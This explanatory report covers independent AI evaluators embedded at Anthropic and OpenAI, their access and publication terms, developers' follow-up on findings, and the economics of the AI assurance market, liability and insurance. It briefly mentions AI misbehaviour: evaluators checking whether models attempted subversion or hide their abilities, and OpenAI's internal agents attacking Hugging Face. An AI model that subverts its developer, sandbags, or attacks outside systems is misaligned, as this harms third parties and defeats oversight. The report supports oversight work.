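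Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on the same day. Less than a week later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked developers to use several independent evaluators, protect them from retaliation, let them publish their methods and findings, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and other groups that could be hired as evaluators, though the conditions would also make it harder for any of these groups to accept weaker terms.

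### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work under the new arrangement (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the terms.

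| Evaluator and host | Team and time | What the evaluators can examine | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Four agreed claims about whether models work against their developer |
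| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of interpretability researchers | The internals of models | How to monitor and debug training runs |
| METR at OpenAI | A first phase on one training run | Samples of saved models, training and test records, and monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many old transcripts | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |

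METR's staff have company laptops and desks at Anthropic, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Such sharing may be more useful than the laptops. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

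OpenAI's agreements are narrower, which has some advantages. Six people with access to a whole company could easily spend months reading without reaching a conclusion. Apollo will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which one clear counterexample would refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising the work around such claims, so that readers know what the evaluators tried to disprove.

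The disadvantage is that the developer can influence what the evaluators get to examine. METR chooses its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit, can ask for more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

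### Who can publish what

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but may not reveal the redacted information. These terms come from Anthropic's announcement, as reported in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

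OpenAI gave its four evaluators different terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers could still miss important information, because an employee's remark may be the only evidence that a test was skipped. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

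Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is the more worrying after the Hugging Face incident, because agents still internal to the developer caused that harm. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version. The committee could act on a bad result, but the bank would not learn of it.

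Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He has a point, because a team that helps debug a training run can't easily judge the result independently. OpenAI may well benefit from Goodfire's help, but Goodfire should not be counted as a fourth outside check.

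### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers all four partners credible, but says the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to that of employees, which supports the criticism.

OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says that each evaluator gets the access its evaluation needs. It says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluators but does not specify how much access they must get. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

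OpenAI can therefore be right about the accord and still fall short of the pledge. Its agreement with Transluce is an early test of which standard it is aiming for. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on "broader and deeper" access, but they have not settled the details. If the next agreement still bars Transluce from publishing results about internal models, it will be hard to describe the pilot as a step towards what Altman promised.

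### What METR found at Anthropic, and what readers could not see

METR's most detailed work inside Anthropic is a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use between 12 August and 29 October. That is about 27 weeks of one person's time, which is small for such a large question but far more than a three-day test.

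METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the gaps in the evidence. Readers can still examine some of the numbers. On Anthropic's version of a public index of model capabilities, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the difference may arise because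 Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement about how much weight to give each figure.

Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate reason. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December. White refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information, but accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work". As a compromise, UK AISI, which already works with Anthropic, could read the evidence in confidence and tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions.

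For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That covers much more than the categories it announced in October, perhaps because METR had begun the work in August. METR's next reports will be a better test of the new terms. Even the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions allow developers to protect critical intellectual property, so a company could follow them and still remove evidence that readers need.

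Despite the redactions, METR's access revealed something the public could not have learned otherwise. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. This was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

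METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's November findings, but readers cannot easily tell which of METR's criticisms changed how Anthropic works.

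### What companies do with the findings

The broadest evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026 and containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. From these, they selected 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

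For each significant finding, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found no such response. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

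These numbers do not show that developers ignored 86% of serious findings. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, especially if the announcement would help attackers, or it may describe the fix without crediting whoever found the problem. If developers had privately dealt with half of the 154 cases, their true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The study also covers only published reports, and evaluators may give a developer their most useful findings in private before release.

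Public evidence could also make developers look more responsive than they are. A company may announce a safeguard that doesn't work, or credit an outside report for a change it had already planned. Some problems also have no specific fix. Every leading model is still vulnerable to some attacks, so a new report of a successful attack may only add to a list the developer is already working through.

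The study is much better evidence that outsiders cannot check whether developers follow up. Casper and his colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. Developers could adopt a simple version now. For each serious finding, the company would say by a fixed date whether it had fixed the problem, disputed it or accepted the risk, and the evaluator would then retest. An embedded evaluator could also check private fixes, which a study of public documents cannot count. The terms Anthropic and OpenAI have announced so far deal mainly with access and publication, and much less with what the company must do after a bad result.

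### Does working inside a company make evaluators too friendly?

Chiodo worries that embedded evaluators will get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An evaluator might accept a colleague's explanation that needed another week of checking, though neither of them suggests that anyone would lie.

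METR says its need for good relationships with developers affected the pilot in early 2026. It let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information, and it objected to redactions only when they seemed important. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each choice is reasonable, but they all favour the companies. METR also made them before it had desks at Anthropic, so keeping evaluators out of the building would not remove the pressure to stay on good terms with a company whose permission they need to work.

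Working closely with Anthropic has not stopped METR from criticizing it so far. After months of access, METR said that Anthropic's public wording was less informative than it could have been, that the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, and that most of the best evidence was missing from its own report. An outsider could not have made these criticisms with the same authority. But this is one evaluator's early record, and it does not show what will happen after three years of close contact. Gyges argues that METR's personal ties to AI companies already disqualify it.

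Outsiders who test a nearly finished model for three days are unlikely to become friends with its makers, but they may also learn very little, as Apollo's results on Astra show. For frontier developers, closer access seems worth the risk of capture, because others can partly correct for a friendly evaluator but cannot make up for evidence that no outsider has seen. For example, evaluators could rotate their staff every year, and a second organisation could review a sample of their unredacted work.

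Six people may also be too few. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since nobody else can properly judge that role's work. By that standard, METR's group at Anthropic can cover only part of the company. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

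## How large is the sector, and who earns money in it?

The best official count of the AI assurance sector is from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, employed 12,572 people to do it, and added £1.01 billion to the economy. METR's six people at Anthropic do some of the most closely watched work in the field.

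That last figure is gross value added (GVA), which is roughly what firms earn minus what they pay other firms for goods and services. Suppose the refund agent's supplier pays a consultancy £50,000 for a review, and the consultancy spends £10,000 of it on a testing tool. The two sellers' combined revenue is £60,000, but their combined GVA is only £50,000. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountants' body ICAEW, calls the £1 billion "revenues", which understates the firms' sales. Across the whole British AI sector, revenue in 2024 was about twice GVA, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. At the same ratio, assurance firms' revenue would have been about £2 billion.

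DSIT counts advice, training and help with procedures as well as technical tools for assessing AI systems, so a training course for the bank's managers counts alongside an attempt to trick the refund agent. The count measures sales rather than quality. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics that could lead to harm.

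The 524 firms fall into four groups: 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 assurance specialists, and 33 companies that use AI and assure it in-house. DSIT suggests that developers are the largest group because they can see how a model was made, while outsiders struggle to get access. The UK government acknowledged in 2025 that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market.

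DSIT also says that Britain's assurance market is larger, relative to its economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France. The American economy is several times the size of Britain's, so the American assurance market could still be much larger in absolute terms.

### From 17 specialists to 84

DSIT compares the 84 specialists in its study with the 17 in an earlier official study and concludes that the number has grown significantly in two years. Different consultants made the two counts using different definitions, which weakens the comparison.

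The earlier study is DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (2023). Britain has no official industry code for AI, so the researchers used glass.ai software to read websites, news and social media. They added names from business databases, filtered the list by keywords and categories, and checked the main data by hand. This left 3,170 AI companies, of which 17 were dedicated AI assurance companies. To count as dedicated, a company had to earn most of its money from its own AI service, product, platform or hardware. A consultancy that reviewed other companies' AI could easily fall outside that definition.

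Frontier Economics, a consultancy, made the later estimate. It used a looser test, counting a firm as a specialist if assurance was part of its core offering. DSIT's main report does not explain how Frontier found the firms and leaves the full economic assessment to an annex. In an earlier project on data assurance, Frontier used software to read more than two million British business websites, according to the ODI's *Data assurance market*. Any count made this way depends on how companies describe themselves, and a consultancy can easily add "responsible AI" to its website.

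The financial figures also suggest that the two counts are not comparable. The 17 firms in the first study had just over £34 million in annual revenue, or about £2 million each. The 84 in the second contributed £360 million in gross value added (GVA), or about £4.3 million each. Even if all of the first group's revenue had counted as GVA, the specialists' contribution would have grown more than tenfold. DSIT describes most of the 84 as small or medium-sized, and the 2023 study found that small AI companies typically had negative GVA because they spent so much on development. A few larger specialists may account for most of the £360 million, or the second study may have estimated GVA differently.

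The two counts were also made less than two years apart. DSIT published the first in March 2023, and Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site, shows that Frontier's contract ran from November 2023 to March 2024. The number of specialists has very probably risen, but the counts do not establish that it grew fivefold.

The research cost £159,725, according to the same contract notice, which is modest for a study on which so much later writing relies. The industry body techUK was still using the study's figures in 2026, in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*. Those figures describe the market as it was nearly three years ago, and the number of British AI companies grew by 58% between 2023 and 2024 alone.

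### Two official projections for 2035

DSIT's report says that the British market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* explains that this assumes growth at a similar rate to the previous five years, even if many of today's barriers remain. If g is the yearly growth rate and 2024 is the starting point, then:

1.01 × (1 + g)¹¹ = 6.53

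This gives a growth rate of about 18.5%. Five years is a short record for a new industry, and growth rates can easily be high when the starting point is small.

In September 2025 the UK government published a much higher figure, £18.8 billion by 2035, "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". The increase comes from a more optimistic scenario, in which the market grows by about 30.5% a year, rather than from newer data, since the starting point is still £1.01 billion in 2024. The government does not explain how it calculated the figure. Twelve extra percentage points of growth a year nearly triple the result, so both projections reflect their assumptions more than the market.

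For comparison, the British cyber-security industry has a GVA of about £9.1 billion, up 17% in a year, according to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). To reach £6.53 billion, AI assurance would have to grow by slightly more than 17% a year for 11 years. This is ambitious but possible, since the AI industry it serves doubled its GVA between 2023 and 2024. The higher projection would make AI assurance twice as large as the cyber-security industry is now. For 2026, the two growth rates imply a market of between £1.4 billion and £1.7 billion, which is probably the best estimate the official data allow.

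The September 2025 document also says that DSIT's 2024 research found "161 UK-based assurance firms", but its foreword repeats the figure of 524. The lower figure may leave out AI developers or firms with headquarters abroad, but the document does not explain the difference, so the 161 is not reliable evidence that the industry has shrunk.

### Why the forecasts cannot be added or compared

Commercial forecasts vary far more than official ones. Some put worldwide spending on "AI governance" in 2025 at $250 million to $350 million. Others put spending on bias audits above $600 million, although bias audits are only one part of AI governance.

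The largest estimate in circulation comes from the press release for *Assuring growth* (2024), a report by analysts from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. The foundation says that the world market should be worth $276 billion by 2030, and that Britain could gain more than £18 billion a year by then. The market estimate covers firms working on the "safety, security and reliability of AI products", which includes a great deal of engineering that no auditor would do.

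| Figure | Place and year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million to $350 million | World, 2025 | "AI governance" |
| More than $600 million | World, 2025 | Bias audits only |
| £1.01 billion (about $1.3 billion) | UK, 2024 | Value added by commercial AI assurance |
| £6.53 billion | UK, 2035 | The same, if past growth continues |
| £18.8 billion | UK, 2035 | The same, if barriers to AI adoption fall |
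| More than £18 billion | UK, 2030 | Safety, security and reliability of AI |
| $276 billion | World, 2030 | Safety, security and reliability of AI |

These figures appear to describe different markets, because the one for Britain is about four times the world total. If they described the same market, worldwide spending would have to almost quadruple every year to grow from $350 million in 2025 to $276 billion in 2030. For comparison, DSIT quotes an estimate of $184 billion for the entire global AI industry in 2024.

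The figures differ because forecasters define the industry differently. Some count only software for keeping records of AI systems, while others include consultants, security products or the salaries of a developer's own testers. Some measure sales and others measure value added. Forecasters may also sell their reports to companies in the industry, who have little reason to object to a high estimate.

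Readers can easily miss these differences when the numbers appear together. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) quotes the $276 billion, the £1.01 billion and the £18.8 billion in consecutive sentences. The British projection of £18.8 billion for 2035 does not confirm the think tank's similar figure of £18 billion, which is for five years earlier and covers a wider set of products.

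The same paper shows how much the sector's estimated size depends on what counts as AI assurance. It describes QinetiQ, a British company that tests equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites under a £1.5 billion contract. Most of the work is ordinary military testing, but some of it involves autonomous aircraft. Counting the whole contract as AI assurance would add more to the market estimate than all 524 firms contributed in a year.

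### The forecast for sustainability assurance

Sustainability assurance, in which outsiders check what companies report about things like their carbon emissions, is a close comparison because it is also a young market and many of the same accounting and certification firms compete in it. In 2023 the research firm Verdantix overestimated how large this market would be in 2025.

Many firms had expected much of the demand to come from an EU law that required companies to have their sustainability reports checked. In April 2025 the EU postponed the first reports of many companies by two years. Accounting firms that had already hired staff for this work still had to pay them, even though clients whose reports were postponed did not need the service yet.

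A forecast that relies on a new law depends partly on what politicians decide. AI assurance is less exposed to this risk where customers want it for their own reasons, as the bank does. The forecasts for AI assurance rarely separate this demand from demand created by law, so readers cannot tell how much would disappear if a government changed its plans.

### Developers and specialists

The British data show roughly who earns the money. Specialists account for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion, and developers, diversified firms and in-house teams account for the other £0.65 billion. DSIT does not break down that £0.65 billion, but it says specialists and developers together employ 96% of the workforce, so developers probably earn most of it.

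This is partly because a developer can sell testing tools or advice to customers who already buy its AI. For the bank, a fraud test from the company that built the refund agent would be convenient but not independent. The specialists' customers are mainly in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, industries that paid for checks on other products long before they bought AI.

Audits of frontier developers are a very small part of the business. Suppose 15 developers each bought a limited audit (AAL-1) every year at $450,000, the middle of the range Brundage and colleagues estimated, and another five bought a moderate one (AAL-2) at $1 million. Together they would spend less than $12 million a year, or about 1% of the value that the British industry adds. A specialist firm that wants to grow quickly will therefore look for customers among the thousands of companies that use AI,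 even if the most serious risks are at the few that develop it.

### Start-ups and their investors

Investors have put much more money into AI testing since the first British study. The 17 specialists in that study had raised a total of £18 million since 2016. Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs that worked with Anthropic on secure hardware, announced $80 million of funding in September 2025, about three times that total. AIUC, which sells certificates and insurance for AI agents, announced a $15 million first round in July 2025.

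Rounds of this size are unusual even in cyber security, where specialised British firms raised £184 million in 47 deals during 2025, or about £3.9 million per deal. The investments in Irregular and AIUC do not measure spending on audits, because they reflect only what investors hope the companies will earn. Irregular's investors may expect it to sell defences as well as tests, and AIUC's may care more about insurance premiums than certificates.

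The British government still describes the incentives to invest in new assurance methods as weak. A method for testing whether a model hides its abilities might take years to develop, and competitors can use it for free once it is published. Software that keeps a list of a company's AI systems is easier to sell year after year than such a method.

### Security companies buy the testers

Security companies can reach customers that a small AI tester cannot. The UK government's *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* found that firms securing AI systems were typically small, with a median of 16 staff in Britain. They compete with more than 50 larger multinationals, which will probably be important for reaching big companies, according to the analysis.

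Several large security companies entered the business through acquisitions in 2025. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July, for more than $600 million according to press reports. In September, F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI for $180 million, and Check Point announced that it would buy Lakera. All three targets sold tools for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and products for protecting those systems.

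F5 paid about £133 million, equal to nearly three-quarters of what all specialised British cyber-security firms raised from investors that year. Selling to a security company may therefore be a more realistic way for the founder of a small testing company to make money than building a large independent auditor.

A bank that gets its network security from a company that has bought an AI testing firm can add AI testing to the same contract. This saves the bank time, and the tester no longer has to find each customer itself. But the seller profits both from finding a weakness and from selling the product that fixes it. The bank could ask another firm to retest the AI agent after the fix.

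### Accountants, certifiers and public customers

Accounting and certification companies had small AI assurance teams when Frontier made its count. If specialists and developers employ 96% of the workforce, about 500 people remain for the 182 diversified firms and 33 in-house users, or just over two per firm. Some of these firms probably had much larger teams, and others only one person working on AI part-time.

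Accounting firms and certifiers have an advantage because they already have clients. An accountant who examines a supplier's controls for a SOC 2 report can also offer the AIUC-1 tests. Certifiers earn repeat fees from the same customer, because both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 require regular rechecks. A certificate with frequent checks is better business for these firms than a single report, and it is often more useful to the customer.

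Governments also buy assurance, but they do some of the work themselves, which brings the industry no income. In 15 interviews with government representatives and industry suppliers, Karner and colleagues found that British intelligence agencies mostly use their own staff, because they adopted AI before there was much assurance to buy. One of them, GCHQ, gives away a tool called Bailo, which keeps records of AI models. Police forces paid the National Physical Laboratory to test the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Only the police work would clearly show up in sales figures, although the agencies' own checks may be just as thorough.

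### Grants and donations

DSIT's figures leave out charities, universities and other research organisations because they do not sell commercial services. The figures therefore miss much of the best-known work on frontier models, including the kind that METR does.

Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop and promote standards for audits. AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to support 14 staff for two years. By the paper's estimates, $7.5 million would pay for 12 to 25 limited audits. The sum is half of what AIUC raised in its first investment round, and AVERI will have no income from selling certificates once it is spent.

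Government grants are of a similar size. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a British competition that ended in March 2025, gave four teams a little over £500,000 in total to develop ways of auditing AI for bias. The government then set aside £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round in spring 2026. The £11 million is about 1% of the industry's yearly value, but it can pay for work that customers would not, such as new tests for highly capable models.

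Donors can also fund research that anyone can use, and they do not need repeat business from developers. But a donor can change its priorities as suddenly as a customer can. A non-profit that depends on two or three foundations may have to lay off experienced evaluators after one rejected grant application, and few other organisations could replace them quickly.

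## What would make customers pay for verification?

Grants and donations fund checks that customers do not buy. Some of these checks may not be worth their cost, but customers also turn down worthwhile audits. They often cannot tell a careful supplier from a careless one, and a company has little reason to pay to prevent harm to others.

### When buyers cannot judge quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

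The same thing could happen in the market for refund agents. Suppose half the suppliers test their agents carefully. Their agents are each worth $100,000 a year to the bank and cost $80,000 to provide. The other suppliers skip the testing, and their agents are worth $40,000 and cost $30,000. A bank that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70,000. The careful suppliers would lose at least $10,000 on every contract, so they would leave the market or stop testing.

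An audit that costs $10,000 and reliably identifies the careful suppliers would solve this. The bank would pay up to $100,000 for an audited agent, enough to cover the agent and the audit and leave $10,000 for the bank and the supplier to share. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that, without audits, a less cautious frontier developer can make the same safety claims as a responsible one at lower cost.

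But the bank must also be able to judge the audit's quality. If a $2,000 audit produces a certificate that looks just as good, suppliers will buy that audit, and thorough auditors will lose business just as careful suppliers did. In a January 2026 study for the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College, Karner and colleagues found that British assurance firms struggle to demonstrate the quality of their work because standards and certification are lacking. Demand for audits could therefore grow quickly without producing many good ones.

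Buyers also have a reason to wait for each other to pay for an audit. Suppose an audit of an agent costs $40,000 and would be worth $10,000 to each of ten banks. Together the banks would gain $100,000, but none of them would pay for the audit alone. The agent's supplier can avoid this problem by paying for one audit and recovering the cost through its prices.

### Who bears a $10 million loss?

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of an AI failure that causes a $10 million loss. If the company pays $40,000 for an audit and fixes what the auditor finds, the chance falls to 1%. The average yearly loss then falls from $200,000 to $100,000, a saving of $60,000 after the cost of the audit.

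A company that considers only its own money makes a different calculation. If it would bear L dollars of the loss, the audit pays for itself only when

0.01 × L > $40,000

L must therefore be more than $4 million, or 40% of the total loss.

| Situation | Loss the company bears | Average yearly saving to the company | Does it buy the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must pay for everything | $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
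| It splits the loss with its customers | $5 million | $50,000 | Yes, but only just |
| It has $2 million and then goes bankrupt | $2 million | $20,000 | No |
| Its contract caps its liability at $500,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Strangers bear the loss and cannot recover it | Nothing | Nothing | No |

Reputation can bring a company's interests closer to everyone else's, because a company that would lose business after a scandal has a reason to buy an audit even if nobody can sue it. Assurance firms told the DRCF, a group of British regulators, that reputation was their customers' main reason for buying, although laws were becoming more important. But reputation protects outsiders only if the public finds out which company caused the harm.

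The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how little an outsider can demand. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* described the dispute in September. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Stricter liability would move companies up the table, though it would have less effect on a start-up that goes bankrupt.

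### Contract terms

Unlike a stranger, a business customer can ask for an audit before it signs a contract. The bank could insist that the supplier accept liability of more than $4 million, and the supplier would then want the $40,000 audit for its own protection. Or the bank could require an audit report, with new tests after each major update. Requiring a report is easier to negotiate, but the bank then has to know which audit to ask for.

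In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser says the clearest reason for a company to get an AIUC-1 certificate is that buyers ask for it. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, presents its certificate as a way to win the confidence of large companies. It also says that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer finished the process in four weeks. If that is typical, a large platform's certification could make audits much cheaper for the smaller companies that build on it. However, most public accounts of this demand come from companies that sell or hold certificates, and these accounts do not show how many contracts require one.

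Contracts are much less effective against frontier developers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. If the refund agent's supplier pays $300,000 a year for its model and a fault in the model causes $10 million of wrongful payments, the supplier can recover at most $300,000. Developers do promise to defend customers against claims that a model infringed intellectual property, but not against claims of discrimination, injury, defamation or fraud.

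Even large companies often accept these terms because they have only a handful of frontier developers to buy from. Brundage has suggested that big companies might make audits a condition of purchase, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. A single bank has little chance of getting a developer to agree to this, but a group of large banks asking for the same audit might succeed.

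### Public procurement

Governments can make audits a condition of purchase too, and some buy on a scale few companies can match. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. They also want governments to require frontier developers to hold explicit insurance for AI risks.

In Britain, the people Karner and colleagues interviewed gave practical reasons for wanting outside checks. Officials were wary of suppliers' safety claims because the companies were assessing themselves, and many departments lacked the staff to run the tests. Interviewees found the Ministry of Defence's AI policy, JSP 936, useful for starting conversations about assurance but not detailed enough. The ministry's AI centre has set up a "Model Arena", in which suppliers compete to show how their models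 perform on military tasks. One official described a possible next step in which the government would set the criteria and pass mark, contractors and other outside firms would check systems against them, and the government would then validate each system with its own tests or a third party's.

Late funding and slow procurement are the main obstacles in British defence. Much of the money for autonomous systems will not arrive until 2027, and an official warned that if the ministry bought models the way it buys tanks, "you'll get one model a decade". Police forces cannot describe their needs to the whole market because their work is sensitive, so they return to the same few companies that already have clearance. A new testing firm might never hear about a contract, even if it were better and cheaper.

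These interviews show why officials want assurance but not how much they will buy. Even so, procurement is probably the quickest way for a government to create demand, because a department can change its own contracts without waiting for a new law.

### Investors

An investor in an AI developer shares the cost when something goes wrong. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and CSIS reports that the company has considered using investors' money for future settlements. A shareholder with 5% of a company would bear about $75 million of a settlement that size. A moderate audit (AAL-2) starts at about $1 million. At that price, it would be worth buying for the shareholders as a whole if it reduced the chance of a $1.5 billion settlement by a tenth of a percentage point, because that reduction would save them an expected $1.5 million.

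However, the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose cover safety and security, and would probably not have prevented a copyright case. Investors also profit when a company releases a model before its competitors, and can lose only what they invested. If a disaster cost far more than the company is worth, they would be in the same position as the owners of the bankrupt start-up in the table.

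Funds that own shares in many companies have a stronger interest in audits. If a pension fund had invested in both an AI developer and the companies that the developer's agents attacked, it would lose money on both investments. Brundage and colleagues see growing interest in AI risks among investors, but that is much weaker evidence of demand than an investment contract that requires an audit. This has the least evidence of all the possible sources of demand.

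### Insurers write AI out of ordinary policies

Insurers have a direct reason to care about audits, because they pay when a covered system fails. Until recently, many business policies covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. Lyons explains in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) that lawyers call this "silent AI", and compares it to "silent cyber" 20 years ago, when insurers paid for hacking losses they had never priced.

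In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording and has no connection with the standards body ISO, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
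- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a company's products and completed work.

According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. W.R. Berkley proposed wording that goes further than the standard forms. It would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

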